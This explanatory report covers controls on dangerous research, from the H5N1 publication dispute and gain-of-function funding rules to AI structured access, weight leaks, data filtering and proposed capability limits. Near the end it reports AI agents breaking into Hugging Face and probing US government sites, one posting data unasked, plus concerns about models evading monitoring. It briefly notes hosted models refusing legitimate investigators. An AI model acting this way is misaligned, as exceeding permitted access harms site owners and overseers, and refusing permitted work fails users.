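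The Poultry Site's *Consensus Reached over H5N1 Research at WHO Meeting* (2012) reproduces the meeting's conclusions. The group preferred full publication on public health grounds. It discussed redaction with a channel for legitimate recipients, but judged this "not viable" for the two papers because nobody could create and regulate such a channel quickly under so many national and international laws. It noted that the world might need one later. Before publication, the group also wanted a plan for explaining the research to the public and a safety review of the modified viruses.

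Fouchier said in *Go-ahead for bird flu study publication after security check* (2012) that the meeting had agreed on publishing both papers in full for the sake of public health. The Americans had not agreed, and Keim publicly regretted that the meeting had not agreed to publish redacted versions soon. David Fidler, an international law specialist at Indiana University, said in Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* that most participants had apparently rejected the American position and agreed to a delay, hoping Washington would change its mind.

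In the same article Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University who wanted much stricter control of such research, argued that restricting the papers would now achieve little because many flu researchers had seen them. These readers would not have included a terrorist, but copies were already beyond the control of anyone who might later run a secure channel. The same had been true of Shamir's talks and Merkle's paper in the disputes over cryptography.

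### Why nobody built the channel

Board members mentioned export law more than any other obstacle. Alice Gast, then president of Lehigh University, explained in WRVO's *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* (2012) that researchers lose the exemption for basic research if they agree, for any reason, to limit who can read their work. Fouchier and Kawaoka had reluctantly accepted redaction, so both American and Dutch export controls began to apply to the details.

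In the United States, it was legally simpler to publish the details to everyone than to send them to a few hundred foreigners. The government discovered how awkward selective sharing was when the board met again in March and it needed export licences from both countries before foreign experts at the meeting could read the revised papers. The experts received paper copies and had to hand them back. A permanent channel would have had the same problem with each foreign recipient, and the health officials who most needed the details worked in the countries where H5N1 was spreading.

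Freedom-of-information law would have complicated any channel that an American agency ran. Anyone may ask a federal agency for its records, and although the exemptions cover classified information and trade secrets, there is no general exemption for dangerous unclassified research. The government could have classified the details, if it had the authority, but then foreign scientists without American security clearances could not have read them, which would have defeated the purpose. In their own accounts, board members discuss export rules more than this problem.

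No one agreed on a list of recipients, either. People had caught H5N1 in at least fifteen countries, each with its own health ministry, laboratories and vaccine researchers. According to Gottron and Shea, a channel for sharing the restricted details would have needed someone to define which details were too dangerous to print, store them, check the credentials of current and future applicants, and penalise anyone who passed them on. A scientist who used the details in a later experiment would also want to publish the results, so the government might have had to restrict that paper too.

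Accounts differ on how firmly officials ruled out sharing the details with only some people. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist on the board, told WRVO that members heard in March that this "wouldn't be possible". According to the board's own November report, officials had not yet identified a mechanism but were still looking. Ken Berns, another member, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that there was no good international way to forward the details and "no agency was willing to take it on".

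These accounts are compatible if officials, who had been working on a channel for only about three months, thought one might be possible in principle but not in time for these papers. Gottron and Shea thought that enough federal money might overcome the obstacles. They suggested that the government could adapt its existing system for checking the credentials of scientists who wanted to handle dangerous pathogens, so that it also covered access to information about those pathogens. The 2012 failure therefore shows that a government cannot improvise such a channel during a crisis, but it is weaker evidence that nobody could build one in advance.

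### The votes of March 2012

At the end of February, the NIH asked the board to look at revised versions of the papers. The board met on 29 and 30 March and voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further scientific changes.

The board changed its position partly because the modified viruses now seemed less deadly. Fouchier made clear in the revised paper that ferrets did not die after catching his virus through the air, though many people had believed they did. Kawaoka had reported in January that his virus did not kill ferrets either. The board also saw unpublished findings about how H5N1 was changing in nature, which made the research look more useful for monitoring outbreaks.

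In NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority concluded that the papers would not enable anyone to do serious harm in the near future, because neither appeared to describe a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. They also worried that other countries would see redaction as hoarding useful health information. They still wanted Fouchier to leave out any further information that would allow someone to make a virus with both properties.

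The six dissenters thought Fouchier's virus appeared to be as harmful as its natural parent, and that someone could misuse his paper soon. They saw less danger in Kawaoka's paper because his team had used less virulent strains. The dissenters also doubted that health officials could use the findings quickly, because existing monitoring was too slow to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread. Officials who focused on the changes seen in the laboratory might also miss different ones in nature.

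Thomas Inglesby, who directed a biosecurity centre at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, supported the dissenters' position at an April 2012 hearing of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (*Biological Security*, 2012). He said he had seen no public evidence that the modified virus would be milder in people than ordinary H5N1, and that even a strain a hundred times less lethal could put millions of lives at risk if it spread like seasonal flu. Anthony Fauci, who ran the institute that had funded the research, answered the argument about slow monitoring. He said that if the NIH paid only for work with immediate uses, it would not do much research, because most useful knowledge builds up gradually.

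The new facts about the viruses could not settle the disagreement, since results in ferrets may not hold for people and the teams had used few ferrets. The lack of a channel for sharing sensitive research selectively probably affected the outcome as much as those facts did. Imperiale said that members had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing, which gave them a strong reason to publish. The majority that voted for full publication urged the government to build such a channel and wrote that the need had "never been more apparent", and the dissenters agreed. Many members might well have chosen redaction again if the government had offered a working channel.

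The health secretary and the NIH's director accepted the board's advice on 20 April. Collins (2012) gave the value of the findings for flu monitoring as a main reason in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*. By then Kawaoka had presented his methods and results at a meeting of the Royal Society in London. *Nature* published his paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after he obtained his Dutch export licence. The process delayed both papers by several months and removed none of the details the board had first wanted to withhold.

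### Osterholm's letter

Michael Osterholm, who headed the Center for Infectious Disease Research and Policy (CIDRAP) at the University of Minnesota, was one of the six dissenters. On 12 April he wrote a six-page letter to Amy Patterson, the NIH official responsible for the board, and somebody leaked it. He had supported publishing Kawaoka's paper but thought officials had arranged the March meeting to get the result they wanted. He wrote that the agenda and speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". Both Maher's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* and *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision*, from CIDRAP's own news service, quote this passage. Osterholm thought the board had put less effort into weighing risks and benefits than into finding a way out of a difficult situation.

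Keim conceded part of this to the Senate committee, agreeing that the list of main speakers was biased. They were Fouchier and Kawaoka, who wanted their papers in prestigious journals, and a third scientist who worked with both teams. But he said the members were experienced scientists who judged other people's claims for a living, and that they had questioned Fouchier for more than two hours. He described the meeting as an effort to gather facts, not a debate between two sides.

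Patterson rejected the charge point by point. According to CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012), she thought some of Osterholm's complaints came from misunderstandings, and noted that he had not commented on the draft agenda when he had the chance. Fauci added that Osterholm had not named anyone he wanted to hear from. The NIH maintained that the board had changed its mind because it had new information.

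The reply is weakest on the secret briefing. Officials from the National Intelligence Council and the National Counterterrorism Center told the board how likely misuse was and how other governments might react. Many members came away believing full publication would add little to the risk of misuse, and that withholding the papers would probably damage fragile international agreements. Keim thought the briefing greatly influenced the decision. He also said members "pretty much had to take this assessment on faith", because the evidence behind it was classified at a higher level than the briefing. Fauci answered that he trusted the intelligence agencies to tell the board what it needed to know.

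Osterholm did not prove that anyone had set out to manipulate the vote. The new information was real, and twelve experienced members found it persuasive. But the agency that had paid for the research also chose the speakers, and the members could not check some of the most influential evidence. Ehrlich later proposed replacing the board with a presidential commission that had its own staff and budget and set its own agenda. She would have limited a funding agency's role in discussing research it had paid for. She also described how secrecy had damaged the board, whose members could not correct inaccurate leaks without breaking confidentiality.

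### The botulinum paper

In November 2012, the board tried to define which future H5N1 findings might need restricted publication. It listed four features: the research made a virus more harmful, the danger was near, people lacked good vaccines or treatments, and misuse would need little extra information or skill. The board suggested that scientists might delay publishing a finding until a treatment was widely available. Less than a year later, researchers in California applied much the same idea to a bacterial poison.

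Botulinum toxin, which causes botulism, a paralysing illness, is among the most poisonous substances known. Doctors treat botulism with antitoxins that work against particular types of the toxin. In October 2013 Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon of the California Department of Public Health described in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* what appeared to be the first new type in about forty years, from a sick baby. Existing antitoxins did not seem to work well against it. After consulting several federal agencies, the researchers left the toxin's gene sequence out of their publication, and the journal waived its rule that authors must put sequences in a public database.

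This redaction was much easier than the one the board had wanted for H5N1. The authors chose it themselves, they had one item to withhold, and no foreign government had a claim to the sample under the flu agreement. They also set a clear condition for releasing the sequence, which was that an effective treatment had become available. The H5N1 plan had no such condition, so the details might have stayed secret indefinitely.

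By 2015 the sequence was public, and Susan Maslanka and colleagues at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had found that an existing antitoxin neutralised the toxin, which was a hybrid of two known types. The redaction had lasted more than a year and guarded against a danger that turned out to be much smaller than it looked. It also made it harder to discover that the danger had been overestimated, because scientists elsewhere could not study the sequence. Researchers who withhold a detail because they believe no defence exists need to give it, or a sample, to people who can test whether they are right.

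### Structured access

A company with a dangerous AI model has an advantage over the H5N1 researchers, because it can let people use the model without giving them the weights. Toby Shevlane called this structured access in a 2022 paper of that name. The developer sets technical limits on how people interact with the system, and rules about who may use it and for what. OpenAI had done this since 2020, when it kept the weights of its language model GPT-3 and let approved applicants send text to the model over the internet.

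Vetted access is a stricter form in which the developer checks each customer and gives only some of them the most dangerous abilities. Anthropic did this with Mythos in April 2026 so that selected partners could start fixing flaws in their software before attackers had a similar tool. In June it released Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to selected customers, an arrangement that closely resembles the NSABB's plan of a redacted paper for everyone and the full details for a few.

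Hosting the model also resolves most of the questions that Gottron and Shea raised about the H5N1 channel. The developer stores the model, checks the customers, and can end a customer's access if they misuse it, whereas a secret method can't be taken back from a scientist who has read it. Customers can pass on the model's answers, including dangerous ones, but not the model itself. They can also use large numbers of its answers to train another model, as Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of doing. A company hosting a model therefore has to watch for unusually large numbers of requests as well as dangerous ones.

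Export law remains a problem. Lutnick's order of June 2026 required a licence for every foreign user, just as American and Dutch rules had required licences for the foreign experts who came to read the H5N1 papers. The American government took two weeks to approve a list of partners for Mythos 5, whereas in 2012 it had still not settled after three months who should receive the H5N1 details. But in 2026 it was dealing with one company and a set of partners already chosen, and it did not have to satisfy the countries that supply the world's flu samples.

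Deciding who deserves access is still difficult. A developer will find it easier to approve a large bank or software company than a volunteer who maintains a widely used program, although both may need to find the same flaw. Hugging Face's investigators had a legitimate reason to analyse an attack in July 2026, but the hosted models they tried first refused to help. Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager argued in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023) that some safety research also needs deeper access than ordinary customers get, such as the ability to examine a model's inner workings. Developers could provide some of this access on their own computers, but researchers would then depend on the company they were studying.

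### The LLaMA leak

Structured access stops working if the developer gives the chosen users the weights themselves. In February 2023, Meta announced four versions of LLaMA, the largest with 65 billion weights. It offered the weights to researchers at universities, public bodies and companies who applied and accepted a licence that forbade commercial use, and it reviewed each application individually.

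About a week later, somebody posted the files on the message board 4chan through a system that lets downloaders copy from each other. Meta asked websites to remove copies and links, but the files kept circulating. Within days, a programmer released software that ran the smallest version on a laptop, and a Stanford University team used that version to build a chatbot for less than $600. Meta said it would keep sharing its models with approved researchers. In July, it let almost anyone download the next generation, Llama 2.

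In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and criticised the company for releasing such a powerful model with so few precautions. LLaMA's abilities were modest by the standards of 2026, and no one has traced a major disaster to the leak. The case is more useful as evidence about sharing a model only with vetted recipients. Meta had checked who the recipients were, but any of them could pass on a perfect copy of the file, and Meta would have no way to get it back. Each new recipient makes a leak more likely.

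Mistral, the French AI company, shared a model with a smaller group, and it still leaked. In January 2024 a model of unknown origin appeared online, and the company's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of Mistral's older models. The copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a company trace a leak but cannot stop people from using the file. The NSABB's channel would have had a similar weakness, because it too would have given recipients the restricted material.

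### Filtering the training data

A developer cannot redact the dangerous parts of a model's weights before publishing them, because information about a subject is spread over many weights and nobody can identify the ones that hold a particular fact. The developer can train the finished model to refuse certain requests, but much of the information may remain, and people with the weights can undo that training. The closest equivalent to redaction is removing hazardous material from the training data before the model is trained.

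Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). They used an automatic classifier to find and remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained a model on the rest. Filtering lowered the score on a multiple-choice test of harmful knowledge from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so filtering removed about a third of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. The filtered model did about as well as the unfiltered one on ordinary tests, which showed that filtering could be selective. But both scores on the harmful-knowledge test were close to guessing, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much harmful knowledge filtering would remove from a highly capable model.

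For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of open-weight models, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion weights with and without text related to biological threats, then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed. The filtered models resisted training on as many as 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of such text, more than ten times as much as other researchers' post-training safeguards could withstand. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used in training and had no visible effect on unrelated abilities.

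A result from January 2026 suggests that filtering could work better as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford filtered out medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They hid individual tokens from the model instead of removing whole documents, which let them keep more of the useful text. Their largest filtered model was about as good at medicine as an unfiltered one trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing power, and the gap was narrower for their smaller models. But even the largest had fewer than two billion weights, while Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion, so these results may be a poor guide to models of that size.

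O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model can still use the missing information if a user gives it a document containing that information or lets it search for one. Filtering therefore works best for facts that are hard to find elsewhere. After the journals published the H5N1 findings, filtering would have stopped a model from recalling them unaided but would have done little else to contain them.

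Hacking may be harder to filter than biology. A model can learn to attack software partly from the same code and bug reports that teach it to write and repair programs, so a developer who removes too much will also make the model a worse programmer. Moonshot's decision to cut hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro tests this on a very large open model. A developer can also publish the weights of a filtered version and keep a full version on its own servers for vetted users. Biologists or security staff who need the missing knowledge could then apply to use the full version.

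## Moratoria and conditions on funding

Secrecy orders, export licences and redaction apply to findings that somebody already has and could pass on. Stopping the research beforehand avoids that risk, but also gives up whatever the research would have found. Researchers can declare a moratorium, which binds only those who agree to it. A funder can order a pause and enforce it by withholding money, or attach standing conditions to its grants and check every proposal against them. Since 2012 the US government has restrained risky flu research mainly through its role as a funder. It has much less such influence over AI, because private investors pay for the largest models.

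### Leonard Adleman's grant

In 1980 the NSA tried to use research money to gain influence over cryptographers. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university research outside medicine, supported many academic cryptographers. That August the NSF told Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of RSA, that it would not fund part of a project he had proposed. Admiral Inman, the NSA's director, then phoned Adleman and said the NSA wanted to fund that part.

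Adleman had not applied to the NSA, and he refused its money because he feared the agency would restrict what he could publish. He took his complaint to the press. After a meeting at the White House in October, the NSA and the NSF agreed that both would fund cryptography, and the NSF continued to support Adleman.

For a researcher with no other funding, the NSA's offer could have worked much like a secrecy order, without the legal formalities. The offer failed because the NSF changed its mind and Adleman had other funding.

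### The flu researchers' pause

On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced in *Science* and *Nature* that they would stop certain experiments for 60 days. They would not try to make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals, or work with laboratory viruses that already did, but they would continue to study viruses found in nature. They wanted time to explain the benefits of the research and to let governments discuss its risks.

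The pause was meant to last sixty days, but the WHO meeting in Geneva extended it in February 2012 without setting a new end date. It lasted until 23 January 2013, when 40 scientists declared it over. They asked colleagues to keep waiting if their government had not decided on conditions for the work. This applied to anyone in the United States or with American funding, so Kawaoka had to wait longer than researchers in Europe with European funding. The US health department published its conditions in February 2013.

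Nobody is known to have broken the pause. The field was small, the experiments needed expensive high-security laboratories, and a researcher who broke it could not have published the results without colleagues noticing. Waiting a year also did each laboratory fairly little harm as long as its rivals waited too. But the pause began after both teams had finished their experiments, so it delayed only the follow-up work. The scientists who wanted to do that work also decided when the pause would end.

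Funding rules had also come after an earlier moratorium in biology. In 1974 Paul Berg and other molecular biologists called for a halt to some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. The NIH issued safety guidelines two years later. An institution that takes NIH money for recombinant DNA research has to follow them in all its work of this kind, including privately funded projects. The guidelines still apply in late 2026. NIH (2026) has drafted a replacement that would cover all biohazards, and took comments on it until 19 October.

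### The 2012 policy and the 2014 funding pause

On 29 March 2012 the US government placed a standing condition on funding for dual-use biology. Agencies had to check the research they funded for projects that used any of 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, including H5N1, in one of seven kinds of experiment, such as making a pathogen more harmful. When an agency found one, it had to agree on a plan with the researchers to reduce the risk. It could ask them to change the experiment or, as a last resort, classify the work or stop paying for it. A second policy, in September 2014, made universities and other institutions responsible for identifying such projects. Like the recombinant DNA guidelines, it covered privately funded work at institutions that received federal money.

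Several accidents at federal laboratories that summer led to a much blunter measure. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have exposed dozens of colleagues to live anthrax, and the agency had also sent another laboratory a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. Workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. None of these accidents involved gain-of-function experiments, but they made it harder to argue that the best laboratories were safe enough for such work. In July a group of scientists including Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, called for a halt to creating potential pandemic viruses until someone had properly assessed the risks.

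On 17 October 2014 the White House stopped new funding for research that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible between them through the air. It asked researchers with existing grants or private money to stop voluntarily. The pause affected 21 projects. Over the next three years the NIH exempted ten of them, five on flu and five on MERS.

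Virologists complained that the pause stopped work that had little to do with the H5N1 dispute. Ralph Baric of the University of North Carolina had to stop adapting the MERS virus to mice. Ordinary mice do not catch MERS, and it was hard to test drugs or vaccines without a laboratory animal that did. The disease was killing about a third of the people known to have it. The NIH exempted MERS projects in December, after Baric had lost about two months. Supporters of the pause could cite the exemptions as evidence that it left room for urgent research. Lipsitch and Alison Galvani had argued in a paper that May that researchers could answer many of the same questions more safely, for example by studying single viral proteins.

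### The 2017 framework

The pause ended on 19 December 2017. By then, a consultancy had written a risk assessment of about a thousand pages, and the NSABB had advised that only a small share of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight. The health department replaced the pause with a framework under which a committee reviewed proposals likely to create an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen". This meant a pathogen that scientists had made more transmissible or more harmful, and that could probably spread widely and cause serious disease in people. The framework exempted vaccine development and the monitoring of natural viruses.

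The committee approved new work by Fouchier and Kawaoka, which the public learned about from a journalist at *Science* in February 2019. Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby protested that the government was funding dangerous experiments without disclosing who had approved them or why. Officials replied that the reviews involved confidential details of grant applications. By early 2023 the committee had reviewed only three projects.

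The small number of reviews could mean that very few projects were dangerous, or that dangerous ones never reached the committee. Outsiders could not tell which, because the funding agency, usually the NIH institute that wanted to fund the work, decided which proposals to refer. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in January 2023 that the health department had never explained what it meant by research "reasonably anticipated" to produce such a pathogen.

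The best-known example is a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, an American nonprofit, for research on bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In 2016 the NIH decided that the 2014 pause did not cover the work, on condition that EcoHealth stop and report if a modified virus grew much better than expected. In October 2021 the NIH told Congress that mice in one experiment had become sicker than expected and that EcoHealth had not reported this immediately. EcoHealth denied breaking the rules. The NIH said the viruses were too different from the one that causes COVID-19 to have started the pandemic. Even so, the NIH had excused the project from review and then relied on EcoHealth to report any results showing that this decision was wrong.

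More than 150 virologists answered the critics in a 2023 commentary. They argued that American laboratories already worked under strict rules, that "gain-of-function" covered much harmless and useful research, and that broader restrictions would leave the country less prepared for the next outbreak.

### The rules in late 2026

In May 2024 the White House published a policy that merged the oversight of dual-use research with that of enhanced pathogens. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that the policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025 and that institutions had prepared for it. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. The order accused the Biden administration of insufficient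 oversight. An accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), said that policies had lacked enforcement and transparency for decades.

The order also provided for suspending federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until the new policy was ready. Agencies halted 40 projects in 2025, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The 40 projects were still suspended when the new policy came out, more than ten months late.

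The White House approved a new policy on high-risk life sciences research on 20 July 2026. It replaces the 2024 policy, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the official page of ASPR, the health department's preparedness office. The new policy bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and certain projects with foreign partners. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, explains that earlier rules were based on a limited list of pathogens, while the new policy is based on what the research could lead to.

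The government will no longer fund seven kinds of gain-of-function research that it previously gave extra scrutiny. They include making a pathogen more transmissible or better at evading the immune system, and reviving extinct pathogens. The ban on reviving extinct pathogens would rule out federal money for reconstructing the 1918 flu virus, although the NSABB supported publishing that work in 2005. Researchers who break the rules can lose their grants and be ineligible for new federal life-science funding for up to five years. Agencies had 120 days to write detailed guidance, and CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gave mid-November as the date for implementing the policy.

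A new review board partly addresses the complaint that funders judge their own grants. The health department describes the board as an independent third party, but CIDRAP reports that the funding agencies will set it up and receive its recommendations. An agency that wants to fund a project may therefore still make the final decision.

Lipsitch, now at Stanford, had wanted stricter rules for years, but he told reporters that this policy was so uncertain that it could turn out either too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thought its purpose was to discourage all research on infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the policy's broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. The health department replied that the policy does not prohibit essential medical products or aim to stop researchers from publishing.

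Privately funded research remains largely outside the ban. The policy leaves it to a working group of officials, who may propose new regulations or laws. There is a similar gap in the screening of synthetic DNA orders, which suppliers check in case a customer is trying to make something dangerous. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, thinks the government has designed a workable system for the scientists it funds, but its *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls on Congress to cover customers without federal funding too.

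### Public money and AI

Conditions on research grants would bind almost none of the leading AI developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot do not need grants to train their models, so a government would have to attach its conditions to something else they want from it.

A funder could attach conditions to computing time on public supercomputers. Since 2024 an American pilot programme has given academics access to computers and data for AI research. In Switzerland, two universities and the national supercomputing centre trained an open-weight model, Apertus, and released it in September 2025. The larger version has 70 billion weights, one-fortieth as many as Kimi K3. A funder could require tests before such a model is released, and researchers would probably accept because they have few other places to train it. But the condition would apply to some of the least worrying models and not to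 the strongest ones.

Government purchasing affects much larger companies. An executive order of July 2025 already requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet the administration's standards of truthfulness and political neutrality. Officials could likewise refuse to buy from a company that released open weights without testing them first. This could influence Amazon, which makes Ergo and sells a lot of cloud computing to the government. Moonshot would be unaffected because it has no such sales to the US government, though Chinese officials could set a similar condition for their own ministries' suppliers.

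A government can also use its purchasing power to weaken a company's restrictions, as in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military uses. A company that depends on government contracts has to do what the government wants, and the government may not want it to be cautious.

### Pauses by a single developer

AI developers can also stop work on their own initiative, as OpenAI did twice in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after its models broke into Hugging Face in July. It paused training again in late September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. One agent had taken freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being asked. *OpenAI pauses training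 of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes the company's promise to resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

In these pauses, as in 2012, the people doing the work decided when it was safe to restart. Unlike the flu researchers, who stopped together, OpenAI stopped while its competitors carried on. It later said the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". It could not expect the government to make its competitors stop, since President Trump told reporters that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

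### The proposal for agreed limits

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that the leading developers agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents these limits as a way to keep building more capable AI without giving up human control. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

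The proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that exceeded the limit. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a fair description of the text so far, though Altman and Brockman offered it as a starting point and suggested a way to measure capability.

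The measure comes from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had called for shared limits a week earlier. It uses the model's performance in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a text. For each token in a test text, the developer records the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that came next. The average of −ln *p* is called the loss, and perplexity is *e* to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so an agreement would set a value that developers could not go below without the required safeguards.

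Perplexity keeps falling as models improve, whereas many tests of ability become useless once models get nearly everything right. Developers can also measure it before a model is finished. To compare their results fairly, they would have to use the same text and make sure none of their models had trained on it.

### Jared Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), where he published his company's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. His main aim is to prevent AI systems from building better versions of themselves without human oversight. He thinks loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

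Loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, gives Kaplan's figures for several OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Overall ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | nearly the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | nearly the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
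| GPT-4.5 | lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model.

Kaplan also thinks developers could cheat with almost no drawback, by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse while its abilities stay the same. A limit on pretraining alone would also encourage them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that behave in ways their developers did not intend. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning tasks, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) highlights another problem raised in the post, that developers could use the time before a limit loosened to find better training methods.

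Anthropic competes with OpenAI and has its own reasons to prefer one measure to another, but the figures for GPT-4.5 and o3 are hard to dismiss. Kaplan would keep loss and also measure the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

The additional measures would cover more of the danger but would be harder to check. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic in October 2026. Although the company gave it extensive access, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the published report, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and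 disclose the cuts. A competitor deciding whether to hold back its own model would have to trust METR's judgement, much as NSABB members had to trust the intelligence briefing in 2012.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk assessors. They would check its safety practices and report incidents. If other developers did the same, any agreement between them would depend less on each company's word. The companies would also have to comply with antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back what they sell.

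An agreement among American companies alone would not hold back open-weight models for long. Open models are so close behind closed ones that Moonshot or another Chinese developer could soon reach a limit at which OpenAI and Anthropic had stopped. If those developers joined, the proposed condition would be especially hard for them to meet, because OpenAI wants the first limit to depend on whether people can monitor what models do, and a developer that publishes its weights cannot monitor the copies.

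## Journals, websites and cloud companies as gatekeepers

A developer that wants to give its weights away usually needs other companies to store the file and rent out the computers that run the model. Governments can pressure those companies instead of the developer. These gatekeepers either decide for themselves whether to carry material to the public or have to follow a government's decision. Biology journals have had this role for decades and have hardly ever used it to stop a paper. The companies that carry model weights could restrict more, but the restrictions would mostly affect ordinary businesses.

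### The editors' statement of 2003

In the autumn of 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to American politicians and news organisations, killing five people. Politicians and scientists began to ask whether journals were publishing information that terrorists could use. On 9 January 2003 the National Academy of Sciences held a workshop on the question, and the next day a group of editors, scientists and officials met to agree on a response.

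The *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003) had 32 signatories, including the editors of *Science*, *Nature* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (*PNAS*), and an official from the White House science office. Two other signatories, Eckard Wimmer and Ariella Rosengard, had recently published papers on poliovirus and smallpox that caused alarm. The signatories promised to set up reviews for papers that raised security concerns. They said a paper should "be modified, or not be published" if an editor concluded that it would do more harm than good.

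The statement also said that papers must contain enough detail for other scientists to repeat the work. In the most dangerous papers, that detail does the harm. The signatories admitted that they could not define dangerous information in advance. Ronald Atlas, president of the American Society for Microbiology, told The Washington Post (2003), "You know it when you see it." Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, gave the example of a paper on how fast an infection spreads, which could help officials plan a quarantine but also help an attacker get around it.

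Hagmann reports in *Scientific publishers consider censoring "dangerous" research* that some observers saw the statement as an attempt to avoid heavier government regulation. Cryptographers had accepted voluntary review in 1981 under a similar threat. The editors kept the power to make the final decision, which they soon had to use.

### The milk and 1918 flu papers

In 2005 Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University wrote a paper for *PNAS* that modelled a botulinum toxin attack on the American milk supply. They estimated how many people such an attack could poison and recommended precautions for the dairy industry. In late May, shortly before the paper was due to appear, an official at the Department of Health and Human Services asked the journal not to publish it, calling it a road map for terrorists.

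The National Academy of Sciences, which owns the journal, postponed the paper and met government officials in June. It then published the paper in full online on 28 June. Bruce Alberts, the Academy's president, explained in an editorial that the important facts were already public and that the analysis could help people protect the milk supply. The department still disagreed, but it had no legal power to stop the journal. During the delay, which lasted about a month, Wein described the danger in the *New York Times*.

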